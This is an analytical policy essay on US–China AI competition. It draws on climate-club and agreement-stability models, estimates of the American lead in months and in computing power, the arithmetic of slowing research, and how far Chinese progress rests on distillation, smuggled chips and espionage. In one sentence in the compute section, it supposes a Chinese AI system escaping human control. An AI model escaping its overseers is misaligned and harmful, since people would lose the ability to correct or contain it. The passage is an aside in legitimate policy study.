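*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices in chips that could enforce an agreement, proposes a different measure of stability for a race between two sides. An agreement is more stable the less a side can raise its chance of winning by defecting first. As in the RAND model, it is also more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe. This last result is the opposite of Barrett's pattern, in which larger gains from cooperation mean fewer members, because with only two sides a defector cannot count on anyone else to keep the danger down.

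### Leakage

Even a stable bloc may push some regulated activity abroad. Economists call this leakage. If a carbon price makes steel more expensive at home, buyers may import it from a country that has no carbon price. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the cut at home. At a rate of 13%, a bloc that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes reduces world emissions by 87 tonnes.

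*Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) estimated roughly that rate for trade in cement and steel. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) studied manufacturing more broadly and found a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%. Rates were much higher for small open economies and producers of basic metals.

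According to Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, models usually predict more carbon leakage than researchers later measure. Companies' warnings that AI rules will drive development abroad should also be checked against what happens. Broader agreements also tend to have less leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a research review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), reports lower rates in models where a scheme covers more of the world's emissions.

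The leakage percentages don't apply to AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so 13% leakage cancels 13% of the benefit of cutting emissions. If 13% of frontier AI research moved abroad and included the one project that went badly wrong, the move could cancel the entire benefit of regulation. But a developer can't quickly move a large data centre, and export controls may keep it from buying the chips for a new one.

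The design of a rule also affects leakage. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers, so a company that wants European customers gains little by moving abroad. Border charges on the carbon in imports work the same way. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025) expected the EU's charge to be in full operation by 2026 and Britain's by 2027. Neither approach reaches foreign producers that don't sell to the bloc, such as a military laboratory developing AI.

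### Penalties for staying out

A bloc can also try to make joining more attractive than staying out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models 15 countries and regions deciding whether to join a club whose members all adopt a minimum carbon price. Members charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, and without this tariff none of the 15 join.

The figures for the United States show how the tariff works. They assume that the carbon price is $25 a tonne and that the other rich countries have already joined.

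| Tariff on non-members | Net gain if the US joins ($ billion a year) | Net gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from what the United States gains by imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Members therefore want to carry out the threat, whereas many other sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

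A club with stricter rules needs heavier penalties to get countries to join. At a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff lets the club achieve all the possible gains, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than join. An AI bloc could make the same mistake by setting rules so demanding that most potential members stay out.

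Nordhaus also found that tariffs based only on the carbon in imports would do little to get countries to join. American coal power stations emit a great deal, for example, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. Penalties limited to AI products would likewise barely affect a country that wanted AI mainly for its own army or research. Broader trade penalties or a loss of access to chips would hurt it more. But the climate club's penalties only had to outweigh a cost to the United States of about $8 billion a year. A government that expected lasting military superiority from AI would accept a far larger loss.

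The club also depends on outsiders promising not to retaliate. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) consider this promise not credible. If outsiders can impose tariffs of their own, the decision to join becomes either a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody joins, or a coordination game, in which a country benefits from joining only once more than half of the others have joined. In the second case, a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not is safer outside.

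Barrett and Dannenberg tested the coordination game on groups of five students in Germany. In one version the gains from trade were small, and players benefited from joining only if at least four did so. When any single player could link trade to cooperation, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. In other groups the link took effect only if four players voted for it, and it then bound those four to cooperate. Three-quarters of these groups tried it and succeeded.

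The Montreal Protocol has a similar design. It bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and it took effect only after enough countries had joined. An AI agreement could also require a minimum membership, even without trade penalties. If its limits took effect only when all the leading developers had signed, no early signatory would have to hold back alone.

A club might also ask less of reluctant countries. In Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024), countries in a second tier avoid tariffs by matching only a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. This gives the first tier a reason to raise its own price, because doing so raises the price required of the second tier. In the model, the United States and the EU form a stable first tier, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. An equivalent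 agreement for AI would tie other countries' obligations to the leaders' own restraint, which might ease China's distrust of calls to slow down. But AI has no measure of restraint as simple as a carbon price, which such an agreement would need.

### Buying restraint with technology

Rewards are the alternative to penalties. *Side-payments*, a study of climate clubs, finds that one or two large emitters could start a club and pay others to join if the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. In a technology race, however, a laggard that accepts money to stop its research falls further behind. Eventually it can no longer threaten to catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal.

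*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), explores payment in technology instead. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology. In the paper's model, two states accumulate knowledge through research that costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the loser.

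Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, they return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

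Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical example the everyday benefits of AI are large enough that a laggard would race however far behind it was. The results are:

- With a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses to stop because it has a good chance of overtaking. Technology given to it would only speed it up.
- With a gap of two, both sides keep the deal.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it's likely to win anyway.

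Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to give up at any gap, but then the leader has too little to fear from a race and won't share. High stakes can therefore help prevent a race if the gap is right. When AI's everyday benefits are small, a large enough gap prevents a race because a distant laggard gives up even without a deal, but no gap prevents one when those benefits are very large.

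The deal can hold even if the laggard is able to hide some of its research. A laggard might cheat in this way while still accepting the leader's technology, which guarantees that it never falls further behind. Stafford and Trager find that cheating isn't worthwhile for the laggard if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or would be very harmful. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and a leader that expects this won't share any technology. Such a deal would thus be easier to make early than when both sides believed they were close to transformative AI.

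A laggard in AI, as in any other technology, needs a continuing reason to comply, but some of the model's other assumptions fit AI badly. An outsider that can already distil the leader's AI models or download open-weight ones has less reason to give up its research in exchange for technology. In the model, shared knowledge also carries no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested it. But a recipient can retrain an AI system or put it to a new use, and the leader's tests may not cover the result.

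Recursive self-improvement would cause a deeper problem. Stafford and Trager assume that both states make discoveries at the same rate whenever they do research, however much they already know. With recursive self-improvement, the leader would come to make discoveries faster than the laggard, even while the gap in knowledge stayed constant. The laggard's threat to resume racing would then weaken, and the deal could collapse in the same way as one based on money.

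## How large the lead is and how much delay it buys

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best American AI models one to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which leaves little room for rules that slow research. The United States also has roughly seven to nine times as much total computing power as China. That might allow a much longer delay, if laboratories can use the extra computing power to work faster when they need to.

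### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually measure the lead by taking the best Chinese model's score on some index and finding the date when an American model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a better model, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

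The gap for open-weight models also differs somewhat from the gap for Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi. The comparison leaves out Chinese models with private weights.

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

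The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, uses a similar method but runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

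Experts give similar estimates but explain less about how they reached them. The writer Dan Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts it at "several months or more".

A lead of a few months is easier to understand in terms of the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds open models about 4.4 months behind on this measure, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

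### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the American lead varied after Moonshot launched its earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also found a gap of weeks using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but a gap of about five months using Epoch's index.

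| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | US government tests, all subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | US government tests, hacking | About 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 when the weights came out |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
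| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 when the weights came out, 3.1 in December |

Part of the difference comes from what the tests cover. In July, programming and multi-step tasks that use software tools made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. It did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. scaling01 therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The tests in the index also change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists nine tests and many retired ones.

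The measured lead depends at least as much on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern within a single subject, software. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42% against 78% on a test that CAISI built and kept private. Developers can train for a public test, and once several models score near the top, it can no longer distinguish between them. A government that relied on public scores would probably underestimate its lead.

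The gap also varies between abilities, including dangerous ones. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. CAISI's joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models took full control in 20 on average.

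Some of the boldest claims about the gap compare scores rather than time. Stanford University's AI Index report found in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up if progress near the top is slow. Extending a trend is also risky. In June 2026, Dborin showed in *Prediction* that the trend in one index pointed to no gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date. Across 18 benchmarks, Dborin found that the gap had stayed at just under five months.

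Every public index omits models that laboratories have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before selected partners received it in April 2026. American laboratories also test their models more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap. A safety rule that delays only releases would make the American lead look smaller without slowing research.

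A government considering a slowdown needs to know how long its rival would take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 forecast that the leading Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview eight and a half to nine months after its release, considerably longer than the backward-looking gap of about five months. That forecast may prove slightly too long. By early November, seven months after Mythos Preview's release, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 scores about as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

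### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a bloc leads by L months and works at speed p, while outsiders work at speed q. A speed of 1 means one month's worth of progress each month. If q is larger than p, the gap closes after L/(q − p) months. With L = 8, q = 1 and p = 0.75, that is 32 months. The table keeps the outsiders' speed at 1.

| Lead at the start | Bloc at three-quarters speed | Bloc at half speed | Bloc stops completely |
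|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months |

If a bloc with an eight-month lead slows to three-quarters speed while its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after 32 months. The bloc makes 24 months' worth of progress in that time, so it has delayed its own development by eight months, the same delay as if it had stopped until the rival caught up. Slowing down spreads that delay over a longer period, which may be more useful because safety researchers can study each new model as it arrives and diplomats have longer to reach an agreement.

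In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could take a single six-month pause to make its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He thought two evenly matched countries would not have this option, and he wanted export controls to create the lead. The same pause would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, and would leave a country that started three months ahead three months behind.

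The measured lead is well short of two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts it at "at least several months" and argues that the United States could extend it to 12 to 24 months by tightening its export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures. Even so, the paper shows that Amodei's plan depends on a lead the United States does not yet have.

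The outsiders' speed matters as much as the bloc's. If q in the first example were 0.9 instead of 1, the lead would last 53 months, and at 1.1 it would last 23. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that governments should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. That gap could be very different from today's, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

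### Computing power as the larger lead

Estimates of the compute ratio vary less than estimates of the gap in months, as long as they count the same thing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. Wang's figure is about seven to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about three to one, but this understates the gap because the American chips are more powerful on average.

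Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Epoch, the world's largest AI data centre was about as big as Horinger in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. China may therefore be more than two years behind in the size of its largest sites, even though its models are only months behind.

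In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) bases an argument for slowing down on the American advantage in compute. Parrack estimates this advantage at about nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months in research. Laboratories could pace development by capping the compute they devote to research while continuing to sell and use AI. The time gained would also let them better protect their models against theft.

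A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both laboratories have equally capable models. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. On this estimate, research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with 29% of its computing power. With 57%, it would have twice its rival's compute and work about 1.4 times as fast as its rival, or at three-quarters of its own full speed.

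In Parrack's calculation, a bloc can slow down by a quarter and still increase its lead, whereas in the earlier illustration the same slowdown used up an eight-month lead in 32 months. The results differ because the illustration assumed that both sides would work equally fast without rules, while Parrack assumes that the American side starts out nearly twice as fast.

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on which of these assumptions is right. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% before the cap. By the square-root rule, the cap would cut its research speed to a little under half. If its rival works as fast as the company did before the cap, an eight-month lead would be gone in about 16 months. If the company has Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage,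 it would still work at about nine-tenths of its rival's speed, and the lead would last around seven years.

The record since 2023 doesn't fit the optimistic version very well. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would add nearly six months to its lead every year. Epoch's figures don't show the lead growing like this, and Nathan Lambert observes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that America's greater computing power has not widened its lead in capabilities.

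Parrack's estimate can still be right despite this if following is easier than leading. The follower knows which approaches worked and can train on the leader's outputs, and these advantages may roughly offset its shortage of chips. If the leader slowed down, the follower would catch up, but it would then have less to copy and would still have fewer chips. If so, pacing could end the United States' present lead without letting China get far ahead. Nobody can check this yet, since no Chinese laboratory has had to advance the frontier on its own.

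Parrack also argues that the United States could stay stronger even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, because it could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and American laboratories together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. This argument works only while the models are about equally good. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to take full control of a program, and nine times as many copies might have failed too. Having more well-behaved American systems also would not necessarily protect anyone from a Chinese system that escaped human control.

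### How the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies remained rivals. With a nine-to-one American lead in computing power, an American company with a quarter of the national total would still have 2.25 times as much as China. By the square-root rule, it would work 1.5 times as fast, down from 1.9, and would need 44% of its computing power to keep level with China. A company with less than a ninth of the American total would fall behind. Complete pooling would also be very disruptive for China, because it would have to take chips away from every business and agency that uses them. Pooling would therefore make pacing harder for the United States, but probably not impossible.

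A failure of export controls would be more serious, because China's own chip production is far below Nvidia's. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of the advanced memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

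Legal sales of finished chips could shrink the lead in computing power much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would probably have little trouble powering them. Wang notes that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. If such sales cut the leading laboratory's advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, it would need 57% of its computing power to match its rival, about twice the share it needed before. Washington can't easily take back chips once they are sold, so a bloc that plans to rely on compute while it gives up part of its lead in models has to keep the controls in place for as long as its slowdown lasts.

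The United States might also lose its lead without noticing in time. A government that wanted to stay three months ahead would need to measure the gap more precisely than anyone now can. Kimi K3 scores 155.5 on Epoch's index by scaling01's calculation, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on that index rises by about 14 points a year, so the interval covers nearly four months of progress. Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private, which would hide part of their progress. But the mistake would be easy to correct on Parrack's figures, which imply that a laboratory that found itself two months behind could catch up in a little over two months by returning to full speed.

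### If AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement could make that mistake much harder to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research speed doubles with every six months' worth of progress, and that two laboratories with equal computing power are six months' worth of progress apart. The leader then works twice as fast as the follower. Three months later, its lead has grown to more than 12 months' worth of progress, but the follower is on the same path and still reaches each point about 4.3 months after the leader did. A 4.3-month pause would therefore erase the leader's whole advantage. If research speed did not rise with progress, the same pause would leave the leader nearly two months ahead.

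A lead of a few months can therefore be decisive if one side could use it to disarm or permanently outcompete the other. But the same process makes computing power more valuable. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. Parrack likewise expects extra compute to accelerate research more and more as AI improves.

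In the invented example, a laboratory with Parrack's 1.9-fold speed advantage could fall up to about five and a half months' worth of progress behind its rival and still overtake it. If it fell further behind, the rival's better models would more than make up for having fewer chips, and the rival would pull away. If research speed doubled only with every 12 months' worth of progress, the limit would be about 11 months. The faster AI accelerates its own development, the less a bloc relying on its computing power can fall behind and still catch up.

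## How far outsiders depend on the leaders' progress

Chinese developers could learn from American models throughout the period when Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months. To judge how fast they would advance if American companies slowed down, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capability comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff, the use of American models in research, and the reinforcement-learning environments that Chinese companies buy (practice tasks that score a model's attempts).

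### How following changes the arithmetic

In the earlier example, a bloc with an eight-month lead slowed to three-quarters speed while outsiders kept a speed of 1, and the gap closed in 32 months. If half of the outsiders' speed instead comes from following the bloc, that half shrinks by a quarter when the bloc slows, so the outsiders' speed falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The gap then closes in 8/(0.875 − 0.75) = 64 months. The one-half is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

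| Share of outsiders' speed that comes from following | Their speed after the bloc slows to 0.75 | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32 |
| One quarter | 0.94 | 43 |
| One half | 0.875 | 64 |
| Three quarters | 0.81 | 128 |
| All | 0.75 | Never |

Outsiders could spend the first months copying what the bloc already knows, but would find less to copy as they got closer. Suppose they move at 0.5 of full speed alone, and copying adds 0.5 when they are eight months behind, 0.25 when they are four months behind, and nothing when they are level. If the bloc moved at 0.75, its lead would shrink towards four months and stay there, because at that distance the outsiders would also move at 0.75. They would overtake only if the bloc moved slower than 0.5.

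One-half is a plausible figure. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese laboratory's own speed would then be about 0.53 of the American one's, and following could supply the rest. But this inference relies on one rough estimate, and some of the Chinese laboratory's computing power comes from American chips.

### Distillation

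Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that large AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones. The dispute is about rivals distilling a company's models against its terms of use, often through fake accounts.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

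In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In their advisory, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

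These counts don't measure how much the exchanges helped the companies. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the effect in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of text) per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used a comparable set of 20 billion, so that much data could noticeably improve a model. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

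Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had three-tenths. The gains also vary a lot between subjects and are smaller when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a mathematics competition. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

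*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives the main reason to think distillation matters less. It argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. Training on another model's answers can help it get started, but cannot replace its own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a model could learn to reason this way without any examples from a stronger one, although the process was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay American experts.

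Lambert agrees that distillation is losing importance, and adds in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to be used as a teacher for Kimi K3. But Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot in July of trying to take proprietary functions from Fable. Even if such an attempt came too late for K3, it may still help Moonshot's next model.

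Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic wants protection from cheaper competitors, while Zyphra trains on other models' outputs and Lambert builds open models. But the technical argument is specific about which stages of training benefit from distillation, while the public part of the government's case consists mostly of figures on the volume of distillation. Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories a good deal of time and money, but it is probably not the main source of their progress.

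tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they consider it both significant and fixable. The agencies recommend better detection, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The last measure would also give worse answers to honest customers whom a company wrongly suspected. Lambert considers a complete block almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models, because distillers can spread requests over many accounts and resellers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubts that the government's plan will trouble Chinese laboratories much. A company could close most of the channel by keeping its best model inside its own products, but it would lose the customers who build on that model.

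### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips may supply most of the computing power that China adds. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In that projection, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued at its usual rate. On those figures, smuggled chips make up about two-thirds of what China adds. By the square-root rule, a laboratory that lost two-thirds of its computing power would keep a little under 60% of its research speed. The loss would be gradual, because chips already in China would keep working.

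Anthropic notes that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of the chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

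Renting chips should be easier to stop than smuggling them, because the data centres are large and belong to businesses that want to keep buying American chips. The US export control agency had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts considered too little to counter smuggling. Devices that report a chip's location would help.

Chips are derived from the United States in tilmanr and Schaeffer's sense, but they keep their value when American research slows. In the 64-month calculation, they therefore count towards the half of the outsiders' speed that stays the same. A bloc that slowed its research without improving enforcement would not affect this source of Chinese progress.

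### Publications, spies and returning staff

Rivals can learn a lot from a new product even when its maker publishes little, because its release shows them that such a product is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, still use far more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they have not been able to copy everything they need.

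There is no public estimate of how much has been taken through espionage. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft. Mahmood also listed espionage among China's routes to American capabilities in testimony to another House committee. These warnings establish a threat, but they can't show how much of any Chinese model came from theft.

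Espionage could also matter more in a slowdown than it does now. Stealing the parameters of the bloc's best model would erase an eight-month lead in a day, however fast either side was moving. The outsiders would still have to figure out how to build the next model, unless they also stole the methods. Better security can make theft harder, but laboratories would have to defend against a state that can keep trying.

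Returning staff are probably a smaller channel. Epoch AI finds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But even one senior researcher who returns may carry home the results of experiments that cost millions. The United States can't readily stop people from leaving, so its best way to limit this channel is to remain a place where they want to work. Visa restrictions could have the opposite effect.

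### American models as research tools

A Chinese engineer can also use an American model to write code, find errors or plan experiments, without training anything on its answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this to speed up their research, but does not say by how much. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

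This use is hard to block because it looks like ordinary programming. Blocking it would also achieve less as Chinese models improved, because Chinese laboratories could switch to those instead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If Chinese laboratories automated their research with their own models, they would progress faster on their own, and a slowdown in the United States would affect them less.

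### Whether slowing American models would slow the world

If Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, the United States might not need a treaty to slow both. *America First*, an essay written after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, makes this argument and calls it speculation. American companies could slow the release of new capabilities more than their internal research, so outsiders would have less to copy while the United States kept its lead. However, this would leave the risks of developing powerful models inside the laboratories.

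The essay also concedes that American laboratories use Chinese inventions. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Data flows in both directions too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in training its Inkling model. Companies that can produce such inventions and training data would still make progress without an American leader. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts attribute the Chinese laboratories' progress to more than distillation, and points to the laboratories' efficiency. Astral Codex Ten disputes that they are more efficient and attributes most such claims to mistakes in counting chips.

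Outsiders would also adapt. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing distillation would set laboratories back temporarily, with independent ones hurt more than large companies that have their own data. In China, TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") already describes shrinking access to distillation and limited computing power, and concludes that China needs a self-reliant cycle of research.

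China's own chip production would take longer to matter. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. But a 64-month slowdown would last more than five years, and in that time Chinese laboratories could replace much of what they now take from the United States. The outsiders' speed would therefore probably rise during the slowdown instead of staying at 0.875. This makes the argument for a unilateral slowdown much stronger for a year or two than for a decade.

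### Measuring the dependence

*America First* proposes measuring what proportion of each new foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. Benchmark scores can't measure this, as SCSP acknowledges. On Epoch's index, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about nine by November 2025. Either better Chinese engineering or better copying could have produced the narrowing.

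A laboratory could measure part of outsiders' dependence by training two identical models, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and comparing how much computing power each needed to reach the same level across many tests. This would measure the benefit of distillation, but not the value of knowing which ideas work.

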